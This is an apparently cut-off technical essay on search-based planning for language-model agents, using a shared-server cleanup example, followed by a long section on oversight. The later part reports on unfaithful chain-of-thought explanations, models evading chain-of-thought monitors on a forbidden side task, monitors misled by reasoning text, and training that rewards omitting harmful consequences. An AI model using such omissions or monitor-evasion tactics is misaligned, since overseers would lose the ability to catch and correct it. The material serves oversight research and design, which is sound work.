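An external tree is worth considering when real actions take much more time or money than model calls, or can't be undone. WebDreamer's extra time per task is reasonable if a wrong click could place an order, and one step of lookahead was enough there. On the server, the controller could have the model predict the result of each proposed deletion or move, and let the agent run harmless commands, such as listing files, without search.

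A tree also suits problems where partial plans are easy to check. In a timetable, for example, a program can detect a double-booked room long before the plan is complete, and dropping that branch saves the work of finishing it. The next section covers such checks. Without them, partial plans are often harder to score than finished ones, and the tree loses much of its advantage.

Search is also useful for making sure that the system considers every option on a known list. If a company has five approved ways to free disk space, a controller can require a prediction for each and record which ones it rejected. A reasoning model on its own may settle on its second idea and never mention the other three. A later section discusses whether a model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it made its choice.

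Tree search is a poor choice for easy tasks, judgments of taste, and cases where the evaluator has no more information than the proposer. It is also a poor choice when each new observation changes the options so much that most of the tree becomes useless.

The builder can decide how much search to use by testing on 100 or more past tasks with known outcomes. The test should compare one long reasoning chain, several sampled plans with a final choice, a one-step search and a deeper tree, all given the same total computation. It should cover several budgets, since the best method at a small budget may not be the best at a large one. It should also record each chosen plan's score and its real outcome. If the scores keep rising with the budget but the outcomes don't improve, the extra search is mostly finding plans that the evaluator overrates, and the builder should search less.

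## Replacing parts of the model with components that can be checked

Searching less limits the harm a poor evaluator can do, but the planner still gets its proposals, predictions and scores from the model. A builder can also move some of this work to a program or to the real environment. Installgentoo wanted this in the exchange with Herd, and a builder can do it to different degrees:

| What does the work instead | What the model still does |
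|---|---|
| A program tests each finished plan | Writes the plans |
| The agent carries out actions and observes the results | Proposes actions and scores the results |
| An ordinary algorithm searches, using rules written as code | Writes the rules once |
| A classical planner solves a formal version of the task | Translates the task |

### Testing finished plans

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed a design called LLM-Modulo. A language model writes a complete plan, and separate critics test it. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible and whether the plan stays within a budget. Soft critics assess matters such as style, and can themselves be language models. A controller collects the problems the critics find and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes a new plan. This repeats until a plan passes every hard critic.

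On the shared server, a hard critic could add up file sizes. If the model proposes moving both the backups (250 GB) and the archives (300 GB) to the second disk, the critic rejects the plan, however persuasively it is worded, because the files total 550 GB and that disk has only 400 GB free.

For problems written in PDDL, the critic can be VAL, a program that steps through a plan using the domain's rules. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, the model solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a domain about deliveries, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. A similar test by Stechly and colleagues reached 60% in Blocksworld, so the figures depend a good deal on the set-up. If VAL accepts no plan, the failure is visible and the agent can ask a person for help.

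Kambhampati and colleagues also tried critics on travel planning, where the best earlier method with GPT-3.5 Turbo had solved 0.7% of tasks. Ten rounds of criticism raised performance about sixfold, which still left most tasks unsolved. The model itself wrote working code for several critics and, with light supervision, listed the kinds of critic the task needed.

The same paper's claim that language models can't plan by themselves is out of date, given Gemini 3.1 Pro's later results on formal planning problems. The case for critics doesn't depend on that claim, because even if 95% of a model's plans are right, a program that takes little compute and catches some of the wrong ones is still worth having.

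Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) object in *Thought of Search* that the proposal doesn't explain where to get a reliable critic when nobody has a formal model of the task. They also point out that the loop may never produce a valid plan. Limiting the number of rounds makes it stop, but doesn't guarantee that it will find a valid plan whenever one exists. Their most interesting objection is that a program able to validate a plan could often generate the legal moves itself, which would remove the need to call a language model at every step.

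A program can list every possible move in Blocksworld, but not every command worth trying on the server. There, it makes sense for the model to propose commands and a program to check them.

The critic can also test unfinished plans inside a tree search and drop a branch at its first illegal step. But the search still depends on the model for anything no critic checks. If the size critic counts a file's space as free whenever the file is deleted, it will approve the plan that fails because of the open logs.

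### Finding out by acting

When nobody can specify in advance what an action will do, the agent can carry it out and observe the result. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) builds a tree search called LATS on this idea. Like RAP, LATS uses Monte Carlo tree search, but it gets the outcome of each action from the environment instead of a model's prediction. The model proposes several actions from a node, the program carries out each one, and the observations become part of the new nodes. The model then scores the observed results. After a path fails, the model also writes a note on what went wrong, which the controller adds to later prompts.

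The table gives success rates with GPT-3.5. HotPotQA contains questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, HumanEval contains programming problems, and WebShop is the online shop. Reflexion is an agent that retries with notes on its failures but doesn't build a tree.

| Method | HotPotQA | HumanEval | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32% | 56.9% | 28% |
| Reflexion | 51% | 68.1% | 35% |
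| RAP | 54% | 63.1% | – |
| LATS | 63% | 83.8% | 38% |

The HotPotQA scores are higher than a real user should expect, because the environment gave the agent feedback on whether its answer was correct. Looking things up added little by itself, since a version of LATS that only reasoned scored 62%, although combining reasoning with lookups reached 71%. The programming result is better evidence because the search ran each program on tests the model had written, while a separate set of tests decided the final score. In the shop, LATS completed 19 of 50 tasks, compared with 14 for ReAct.

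The search still depends heavily on the model as evaluator, because real observations show the current state but not which branch to try next. When Zhou and colleagues removed the model's scores, the HotPotQA result fell from 63% to 37%.

LATS also needs to return to earlier nodes. Zhou and colleagues note that in many language tasks the controller can do this by pasting the earlier text back into the prompt. This restores the model's input but doesn't undo the agent's actions. That is enough for answering questions or testing small programs, which have no lasting effects, but it can't restore a deleted log. They list the need to revert to earlier states as one of the method's two main limitations.

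*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to copies of real websites. At each page, the controller samples 20 replies from the model and carries out each of the five most common actions. A model scores the pages from screenshots, and the search continues from the best page so far. It stops when a score is high enough or after examining 20 pages, then goes to the best page it found.

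With GPT-4o, the search raised success on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena from 18.9% to 26.4%. On the 812 tasks of WebArena, a related benchmark, it reached 19.2%, a relative gain of 28% over the same agent without search. With Llama 3 70B, success on VisualWebArena rose more, from 7.6% to 16.7%. The search agent could take only five actions per task, while the earlier agents could take 30, so it could not finish some long tasks.

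Backtracking is slow in this design. To return to a page four actions deep, the controller resets the site and repeats all four actions. The design also needs a site it can reset. The benchmarks provide one, but the controller can't reset a real shop's site to undo an order and try another branch.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems. To go back, its controller jumps to the address of the nearest page that looks the same after a refresh and repeats only the steps from there. It does this in a second browser tab and compares the page with a stored copy before each step. If the two differ, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab unchanged.

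The controller also sorts actions by whether the agent can undo them. Before a click, it treats most buttons as risky and links as safe, with exceptions for buttons labelled "search" or "back". The search puts off risky actions until there is a good reason to take one. After the click, the controller checks the requests the browser sent. A GET request normally only fetches data, whereas POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE usually change something on the site. If the action changed something, the controller discards all earlier states and makes the current page the new root.

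This agent completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o. It also filtered out invalid actions and varied its prompts to get more diverse proposals, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of safe backtracking. The rules for spotting risky actions can fail. Many sites log a user out through an ordinary link, which the first check would treat as safe, and the second check detects a change only after it has happened.

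A builder can apply the same approach to the server by testing actions on a copy of it. This takes storage and time, and the copy may differ from the original in the detail that matters. For example, if nobody starts the logging service on the copy, no program there has the old logs open. The agent would then see that deleting them frees all 120 GB, but the same deletion may not free that space on the original server.

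### Writing the rules once as code

Instead of predicting each result separately, the model can write a program that predicts all of them. Consider a smaller version of the server problem with only three actions. The data disk has 40 GB free, the goal is 400 GB, and a service has all 120 GB of the old logs open. Restarting the service closes the old logs, deleting them then frees 120 GB, and moving the backups frees 250 GB. A successor function for this needs only a few lines of Python:

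```python
def successors(state):
    logs, backups = state
    result = []
    if logs == "open":
        result.append(("restart service", ("closed", backups)))
    if logs == "closed":
        result.append(("delete logs", ("deleted", backups)))
    if backups == "data disk":
        result.append(("move backups", (logs, "second disk")))
    return result
```

The goal test adds up the free space: 40 GB, plus 120 if the logs are deleted, plus 250 if the backups are on the second disk. From the starting state, this function always produces the same six states and seven transitions between them. Restarting the service and then moving the backups gives the same state as doing them in the opposite order, so the search stores it once without comparing the meanings of two texts. Breadth-first search returns the plan "restart service, delete logs, move backups", which leaves 410 GB free.

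Now suppose the model wrote the second condition as `if logs != "deleted"`, omitting the requirement that the logs be closed first. The function still produces six states, but with two transitions that don't exist on the real server. Breadth-first search returns "delete logs, move backups" and predicts 410 GB free, but the server would have only 290 GB. The correct plan is still in the space, but the search never returns it because the false plan is shorter.

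The plan is wrong in the same way on every run, which makes the fault easy to find. The missing 120 GB is exactly the size of the logs, which points to the deletion rule. A single test checking that open logs can't be deleted would have revealed the fault before the agent acted. Correcting one line then fixes the fault in every later plan. A prompted predictor might mention the open logs in three replies out of ten, and correcting one of the other seven wouldn't change the next reply.

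Cao, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Thought of Search*, give definitions that separate the possible faults. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that action $a$ really leads to from state $s$. The successor function is sound if everything it returns is real, and complete if it leaves nothing out:

$$\text{sound: } succ(s) \subseteq \{\langle a, f(s,a)\rangle \mid a \in A\} \qquad \text{complete: } succ(s) \supseteq \{\langle a, f(s,a)\rangle \mid a \in A\}$$

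The faulty deletion rule makes the function unsound. If the model had left out the action that moves the backups, the function would be incomplete, and the search would wrongly report that no plan exists. Likewise, a goal test is sound if it accepts only goal states and complete if it accepts all of them.

Katz and colleagues argue that most tree searches with language models give up both properties and are less efficient as a result. They had GPT-4 write a successor function and a goal test in Python for four kinds of problem, while a person who understood the problem checked the code and sent back corrections. An ordinary search then solved every problem in the set without calling the model again. The search times are ranges because they repeated this five times. The last two columns give their estimates of how many model calls other methods would need for the same problems.

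| Task | Problems | Calls to write the code | Search time for all problems | Tree of Thoughts calls | RAP calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 1,362 | 2.2 | 1.9–6.8 s | 102,000 | 245,000 |
| Crosswords | 20 | 3.8 | 5.5–346 s | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Blocksworld | 502 | 3.8 | 0.6–9.7 s | 201,000 | 482,000 |
| Logic puzzles | 4,000 | 2.6 | 2.2–2.5 s | 600,000 | 1,440,000 |

The estimates assume five proposals per state ($b$), a beam of five ($m$) and ten iterations ($T$). For a plan of length $L$, Tree of Thoughts needs up to $bmL$ calls and RAP needs up to $LT + bLT$. For one Game of 24, where $L = 3$, that is 75 calls for Tree of Thoughts and 180 for RAP. These are worst cases, and the Blocksworld figures assume that every problem needs 16 steps, the length of the longest plan in the set. But even if the estimates are ten times too high, the gap is still very large.

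The crossword result is less impressive than it looks, because Katz and colleagues gave the program ten possible answers for each clue, always including the right one. The program only had to fit answers together without generating them, which is the part that needs a language model.

The claim of 100% accuracy also needs a correction. In the Game of 24, all five versions of the program solved 1,361 games and reported that the remaining one has no solution. But the website the games come from ranks them by how long people take to solve them, so this one very probably has a solution. A likely candidate is 3, 3, 8, 8, whose only solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). Python's rounding turns this into 23.99999999999999, and the goal test in the published example accepts only exactly 24. If this is the cause, one test case would have revealed the error, and using exact fractions would fix it.

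### Testing the code

In the work by Katz and colleagues, a person had to find the faults. Cao and colleagues replaced most of that work with tests. For the Game of 24, tests check that the goal test accepts [24] and rejects [24, 1], that the successors of [6, 4] include 24, 2 and −2, and that every move leaves exactly one number fewer. When a test fails, the program sends the model the failing case and asks it to explain the mistake, then rewrite the function.

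GPT-4o needed an average of 2.0 to 5.8 calls per domain, and two is the minimum because there are two functions. The smaller GPT-4o-mini needed up to 10. The final code solved all or nearly all of the problems. A person still had to know the domain well enough to supply the tests, but didn't have to read the code.

Some of the faults closely resemble the one in the server example. In Blocksworld, three of the models wrote a rule that let the robot lift a block off a stack without checking that its hand was empty. If the hand already held a block, that block vanished from the state. One of the tests checked that the number of blocks with nothing on top equaled the number on the table, but a held block is in neither group, so this test would probably not detect the fault. Counting all the blocks would reveal it immediately.

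In Sokoban, Llama 3.1 70B wrote code that let two boxes share a square. When Cao and colleagues left out the test of individual moves, this code passed the remaining tests but produced no valid solutions. Passing tests therefore doesn't guarantee that the code is correct, and the researchers had a separate program check every solution. A builder should check plans for the server the same way.

### Rules for a larger world

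The domains above are small puzzles. *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies generated rules to a simulated home with far more objects. For each type of action, the model writes a precondition function, which determines whether the action is possible, and an effect function, which updates the state. The system needs few functions because actions of the same type have similar effects. For example, one pair of functions for "open" covers both fridges and cabinets. On a server, one pair for "move a folder" would cover every folder.

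TESS also uses the model to translate the instruction into conditions a program can test, choose where to look for objects the agent hasn't found yet, and remove actions that make no sense in context. A version of A* then searches for a plan. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by methods that used the same GPT model without further training.

| Method | Familiar objects and tasks | New objects | New tasks |
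|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 55.2 | 21.7 | 53.7 |
| Best of the other methods | 75.5 | 47.8 | 75.0 |
| TESS | 85.1 | 71.4 | 74.7 |

In each column, the best of the other methods had a full description of the home from the start, while TESS had to explore. TESS led by the most on the tasks with new objects, which were also more complex on average.

Generating the rules took only about 6,000 tokens for the whole experiment. But TESS still made 64 model calls per task, 51 of them to filter out unreasonable actions. The filter cut the number of search steps from 112 to 55 but raised the success rate only from 78.5% to 80.0%. Since a search step that uses only code is very fast, a builder could reasonably drop the filter and let the search take more steps.

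Xu and colleagues point out that this kind of search can guarantee a correct and shortest plan if the world model is reliable. TESS provides only part of this guarantee. It estimates three further steps for every unmet condition, which is too many when a single action would satisfy the condition, so A* may miss the shortest plan. The filter can also remove an action that the plan needs.

### Using a classical planner

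When a model writes a successor function in Python, the builder still has to supply the search algorithm. Classical planners come with very good ones, but they need the problem written in a language such as PDDL. A PDDL description consists of a domain file, which lists the types of action with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file, which gives the starting state and the goal.

LLM+P (2023) used a language model to translate a task from ordinary language into a problem file for a classical planner. Later systems also have the model write the domain file. In both cases, the planner does the whole search.

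Whether the plan is right then depends on the translation. Suppose the model translates "without any team losing work" as "every file still exists somewhere". Compressing the archives meets that condition, so the planner may well choose it, and the nightly report job will fail. The planner will have correctly met the goal it was given, but that goal was mistranslated. A person can find the mistake by reading the goal in the problem file, though they may not think of the report job either.

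Kambhampati and colleagues think a language model should do more than translate. A system that only translates can handle only problems the planner's language can express, and it also inherits the planner's difficulties with search. Critics are easier to add one at a time. But they admit that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems its language can express.

Using the model to guide the planner's search is safer. In *SimPlan*, a system by Hirsch and colleagues, planning tools track the state and list the legal actions, and the language model only ranks them. A bad ranking can slow the search or cause it to miss a plan, but it can't add an illegal action to the plan.

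The model can also write the guidance once as a program. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, each model wrote ten heuristics and ten policies for every domain. A policy chooses the next action directly. The researchers tested the programs on smaller problems and kept the best heuristic and the best policy, favoring programs that solved problems quickly. The chosen programs were competitive with established planners in easy domains. Even if a heuristic is wrong, the planner's own rules still determine which actions are possible and whether the plan reaches the goal. An engineer can therefore accept a heuristic that works well in tests without understanding it, but shouldn't accept a precondition that way.

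### What a formal description leaves out

A good argument for keeping predictions in language, as Herd did, is that the model was trained on a lot of text about servers, so its predictions may include facts that nobody thought to put into the rules. PDDL treats unlisted facts as false, so if the engineer forgot about open files, the description implies that no service is using the logs. A prediction in ordinary prose may include the possibility that one is.

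Many tasks also don't fit the available languages. Cao and colleagues tested only problems in which the program can see the whole state and every action has one certain result. Xu and colleagues handle hidden objects, but not homes that change on their own, actions with uncertain results or open-ended instructions. They also assume a known list of actions. A negotiation violates nearly all of these conditions, and the shared server violates several.

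Translation can fail even when a task does fit. In 2024, Cao and colleagues judged that PDDL written by language models was less reliable than other output and hard to evaluate. Evaluation is hard partly because two correct descriptions can look quite different and a wrong one can pass every syntax check.

Translation has been more accurate in newer tests. In TESS, GPT-4.1 translated 96.0% of instructions into the right goal conditions, and a specially trained Qwen3-8B translated 89.1%. When Xu and colleagues supplied the correct conditions instead, task success rose from 80.0% to 82.0% with GPT and from 80.2% to 84.8% with Qwen. Translation errors therefore caused only a small share of the failures. The rest came from other parts of the system, such as exploration, the generated rules or the limit on search steps.

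But these instructions were easier to translate than most real requests. Xu and colleagues started with templates that already had formal goals, such as putting one object on another, and had GPT rewrite them as natural instructions, so every instruction had an exact formal meaning to recover. A condition such as "without any team losing work" may not have an exact formal meaning until somebody asks the teams what it should cover.

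The reply is a good reason not to formalise everything, but a builder can use different forms for different parts of the state. On the server, code can handle disk space, file locations and open files, where the rules are exact and mistakes are serious. The state can also include a prose note on matters such as which team relies on which folder. The search then gets its numbers from the code, and the evaluator reads the note.

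The model's wider knowledge can also improve the rules. Before the agent deletes anything, the controller can prompt the model to list conditions that could change the result but are missing from the rules. If one reply includes open files, an engineer can use a harmless command to confirm that they matter, add a field to the state and write a test. Every later search will then take open files into account, even if the model doesn't list them again.

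Writing rules takes an engineer's time, so it is worthwhile mainly for recurring tasks. If an agent cleans up the same server every week, a few hours spent on rules will soon be worth the effort. For a single unusual request, the agent will probably have to rely on predictions in language and use critics for the few things a program can check.

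## What a written search shows an overseer and what it hides

A person can read whatever a builder leaves in ordinary language. Herd argues for the safety of a loose search on this basis. The agent's plans, the alternatives it considered and the outcomes it expected are all in prose, so people can also write its rules in prose and check each step against them.

Herd doubted that anyone could strictly formalise a rule against harming people, but a language model can apply a rule written in prose to cases its author never listed. Given the rule "without any team losing work", for example, the model will probably recognise a broken report job in a predicted state as lost work, although the rule doesn't mention report jobs.

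### Herd's internal review

Herd's *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* describes how an agent could check its own plans. The controller sends each plan to a fresh instance of the model, meaning a separate call whose prompt contains the plan and the goals but not the discussion that produced them. Herd compares this to bringing in a new person to review a committee's proposal. The review has several steps:

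1. One instance lists ways the plan could fail and describes its worst side effect.
2. Other instances estimate how likely that side effect is, and the controller averages their answers.
3. The controller has the model revise the plan with the problem in view, or asks a person if the harm is too severe and too likely.

For "compress the archives", the first reply might be that a job that reads the archives will fail. Suppose five more instances estimate the chance of this at 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 45%. The average is 25%, so if the company has set a 5% limit on the chance of lost work, the controller asks a person before compressing anything.

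Herd expects developers to adopt such a review willingly, because it also catches plans that wouldn't work. He combines it with safety goals in the agent's instructions, such as asking before spending more than a set amount. He also wants people to review the transcript with help from other AI systems, an idea he credits to the researcher Tamera Lanham.

In the exchange with installgentoo, Herd expected critics to ask how any of this was safer. His best answer is that a harmful plan has to pass review by several model calls that didn't write it. This works well against one-off mistakes, such as a plan that names the wrong folder, but less well against shared ones, because a fresh instance has a new prompt but the same weights. Herd accepts that language models have serious blind spots, and he doesn't consider the review reliable enough for an agent to run unsupervised.

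He also admits that people can't read everything, and guesses that an agent near human ability would produce hundreds to millions of prompts and replies for one useful plan. Even the 480 predictions of a single RAP-style search, at 60 words each, would take a person about two hours to read. Reading a random sample would probably miss a rare problem. If 3 out of 10,000 nodes mention a problem, a person who reads 100 nodes at random has about a 3% chance of seeing any of the 3. It makes more sense to start with the chosen path, any node that comes just before an irreversible action, and any branch the controller rejected despite a high score.

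### What the tree records

A stored tree is still a much better record than most software produces, as long as the controller saves every prompt and reply, not just the chosen plan.

| The tree contains | The tree doesn't contain |
|---|---|
| Every option the proposer suggested | Options it never suggested |
| Every harm the predictor wrote down | Harms it didn't predict |
| The score of each node | What caused the evaluator to give that score |
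| The rule by which the controller chose | Whether the scores deserved to decide the matter |

An overseer can fully inspect part of the reason for a choice. If the controller moves the backups because that branch scored 0.7 and deleting the logs scored 0.6, anyone can confirm this by rerunning the code. A person explaining a decision can't offer this kind of proof. But rerunning the code doesn't explain why the evaluator gave those scores. Even if the evaluator wrote a sentence to justify the 0.7, that sentence may not describe the real cause.

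Omissions are harder to deal with than bad reasons, because there is nothing on the page to object to. Suppose the server agent chooses this path:

| Action | Predicted state |
|---|---|
| Move the backups to the second disk | 290 GB free on the data disk. All backups are intact. |
| Point the nightly backup job at the new folder | 290 GB free. The job runs normally and no team has lost any work. |

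Both statements are true, and the plan meets the goal. But outside contractors can read everything on the second disk, and the backups include the payroll database. None of the predictions covered who could read the files. Even ten reviewers with a rule against exposing personal data could read every node and find no violation if they had only the tree.

The model didn't hide the problem in this example. It may have had no information about the disk's permissions, or it may have had that information and not used it. The transcript would look the same in either case, and also if the model had recognised the problem and deliberately left it out. A reviewer therefore needs some facts about the server from a source other than the planner.

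### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Researchers call a written explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. To test this, they ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint leaves out something important.

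Anthropic ran this test in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a survey of such research in the Brazilian magazine Exame. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

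These percentages may understate how faithful the explanations are. Exame also describes a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

Suppose the server agent's prompt includes a remark that a manager likes the second disk, and the evaluator then scores moving the backups highly, with the reason "the second disk has plenty of room". The free space may have affected the score, so the stated reason has some value. But a reviewer who reads it won't learn that the score would have been lower without the remark about the manager.

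A chain of thought can be useful to an overseer without fully explaining what caused the model's behaviour, as long as it contains enough evidence to reveal bad behaviour. This property is called monitorability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several institutes, recommended that developers read these chains for signs of intended misbehaviour. The paper also warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and that later changes to the models could make it stop working.

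OpenAI has since built a set of tests for it. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, such as whether a planted change influenced its answer. The score in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these tests, is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of real cases the monitor detects and TNR is the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of violations and clears 90% of harmless runs scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, which is why the formula multiplies the two rates. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which introduced the tests in December 2025, reading the chain could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs.

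### Monitorability in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to audit models without relying on their chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter chains, some of them almost empty, that left out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the gap narrowed at longer lengths. Two test settings were exceptions, one on destructive actions and one on health queries. In both, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the chain gave a reason that looked unrelated to the change.

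Astra's actions and final answers, however, were easier to monitor than its predecessor's. In some settings this was a real improvement, because the final answers mentioned the planted information more often. In another, Astra was easier to monitor only because it hid a violation less well. When the monitor could see everything, Astra was still generally harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also measured how well a model can control its chain of thought on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. A model that can do this might be able to keep incriminating text out of the chain. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described the general lack of this ability as reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that most models in the study succeeded less than 10% of the time.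 In OpenAI's September tests on chains of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out a forbidden side task without detection, Astra was substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only its chain of thought. Monitors that could see its actions did much better, and one that could see everything and was set to flag anything doubtful missed almost nothing. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, so a model that is harder to monitor doesn't necessarily behave worse.

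Extra text can mislead a monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security setting. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The published account doesn't give the number of records or explain the result, which conflicts with OpenAI's tests, where reading the chain generally helped. The chain may have contained an acceptable reason for an action that looked suspicious by itself.

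A planner's overseer can allow for both results by running the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once with the written reasons, and investigating if either run raises an alarm. In AISI's setting, this would miss at most 19% of violations but produce more false alarms. It won't help when an action looks ordinary and the reasoning is the main clue, as with moving backups to a disk with free space. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail in this situation.

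The decline doesn't seem to be limited to one model. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its pre-release tests.

### Search in the program, the chain and the network

Most of this research concerns a chain of thought that the model writes by itself. A search controller leaves a different kind of record, and a model can also plan to some extent without writing anything. A planner may involve all three, since the controller can send each call to a reasoning model.

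| Where the search happens | What a reviewer can read | What a reviewer can change and rerun |
|---|---|---|
| In the controller | All nodes, prompts, replies and scores, and the code that chooses | Any node |
| In a reasoning chain | The options the model wrote down, if the provider releases the full chain | The text of the chain, if the provider allows it |
| Inside the network | Numbers that researchers can partly interpret, if they have access to the network | Some of those numbers, with the same access |

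The controller's record has an advantage over a chain of thought because the program passes the predicted state to the evaluator as text. If the evaluator's call contains nothing else about the action, the prediction can affect the score only through that text. In a single chain of thought, the model can write "moving the backups looks safest" after its internal computation has already determined the choice, so the sentence may have played no part in it.

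Builders often lose this advantage by putting the whole history into every prompt. The evaluator can then score an action from the original request and ignore the prediction. Partly for this reason, Herd recommends giving each call a small piece of the task. He notes that models sometimes give the same final answer after someone has changed the intermediate steps. Short prompts reduce this risk but can't remove it, because the evaluator still has everything it learned in training. Short prompts also leave out context that might have helped the evaluator detect the payroll data.

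Oversight also depends on access to the full chain. A company that rents a model may receive the reply without the chain. AISI could process full chains, but OpenAI temporarily required it to process them with only OpenAI's own models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal numbers represent, has found evidence of planning inside the network. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. Before the model wrote the first word of that line, patterns for possible last words, such as "rabbit", were already active in its network. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model ended the line with a different rhyming word. The model had therefore picked the last word in advance and written the line to lead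 up to it, without putting a plan in the text.

Choosing a rhyme one line ahead is very different from comparing four actions on a server, but it shows that a language model can plan beyond the next word. A proposer's list of four options may therefore be the result of an earlier selection that left no record.

How much a model can work out before it writes anything depends partly on its design. OpenAI's Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that this lets the model compute for longer before each token of its chain of thought. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

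For now, a plan with several dependent steps probably still has to appear in writing somewhere. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text when a task required reasoning. When told to think about something else, Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of a sunlit desk and still named the right person in a trivia question, but that question only required recalling a fact. Models can do a growing range of tasks without writing, though. OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better pretraining and some architecture changes both improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor as a result.

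### How training changes what the statements mean

Herd argued that an agent built from a language model faces no direct pressure to deceive unless someone trains it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. That was a reasonable description of AutoGPT, but not of today's reasoning models, which developers routinely train this way.

Suppose a developer trains the predictor and the evaluator together and rewards them whenever the agent frees enough disk space. A statement about the predicted state is then rewarded if it leads the evaluator to pick a good action, whether or not the statement is true. After enough training, "all services are running" could become a signal for "choose this action", though a person would still read it as a claim about services. Training the predictor on observed results, as Gu and colleagues did with web pages, avoids this because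 the reward depends on whether the prediction was right.

Rewarding text that reviewers approve of causes a different problem. If a reviewer penalises the statement "contractors can now read the payroll backups", the model can avoid the penalty by proposing a safer action or by leaving out the statement. Leaving it out is often easier, and a reviewer who sees only the text can't tell which the model did. Herd expected training to be more likely to add hidden information to a model's text than to reverse its meaning, so that the description of a helpful plan would rarely conceal a harmful one. This may be right about secret codes, but a model can leave out a harmful consequence without using one.

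The loop that Herd proposes can cause the same thing without any training. Suppose a harmful plan has a 10% chance of passing review each time the model rewrites it, purely because of the wording. If the controller allows ten independent attempts, the plan has a 65% chance of passing at least once. The controller should therefore limit the number of rewrites and show the reviewer the earlier objections along with the final version.

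Developers know about this risk and mostly try not to reward the content of the chain of thought, but they can still do so by accident. In some of OpenAI's training runs, the models that assigned scores could see the chain of thought. OpenAI investigated and concluded that this had probably not done substantial damage. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with the analysis.

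Some safety methods deliberately reward the chain of reasoning. Process supervision, for example, rewards a model for each good step instead of only for the final answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says this may be the right approach even if it makes the chain less useful for monitoring. In a planner, scores for each step can come from a program or from observation, which would reduce the conflict between rewarding steps and monitoring them.

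Even ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't reward the text itself, has unclear effects on how well models can control their chains of thought. In the March study that The Decoder covered, training on problems with checkable answers reduced this control by more than a factor of ten. In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can increase it, as can training on text that other models wrote. Length may explain some of the difference, since longer chains are harder to control and reinforcement learning often lengthens them. Testing one model version therefore provides little evidence about the next.

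Training can also help. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for chains that carry information about their final output. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the chain $C$ reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output $Y$:

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

If a planner is equally likely to choose any of four actions, the uncertainty $H(Y)$ is 2 bits. A chain that fully reveals the choice carries 2 bits of information about it, and one that narrows it to two equally likely actions carries 1 bit. The method needs no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose earlier training had made their chains less informative, including one trained against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three.

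This addresses chains that conceal or leave out the reasons for a choice. It wouldn't have helped with the payroll data, because a reader can predict the planner's choice very well from the statement "290 GB free, all backups intact" but can't learn from it who can read the files.

### Checks a reviewer can run

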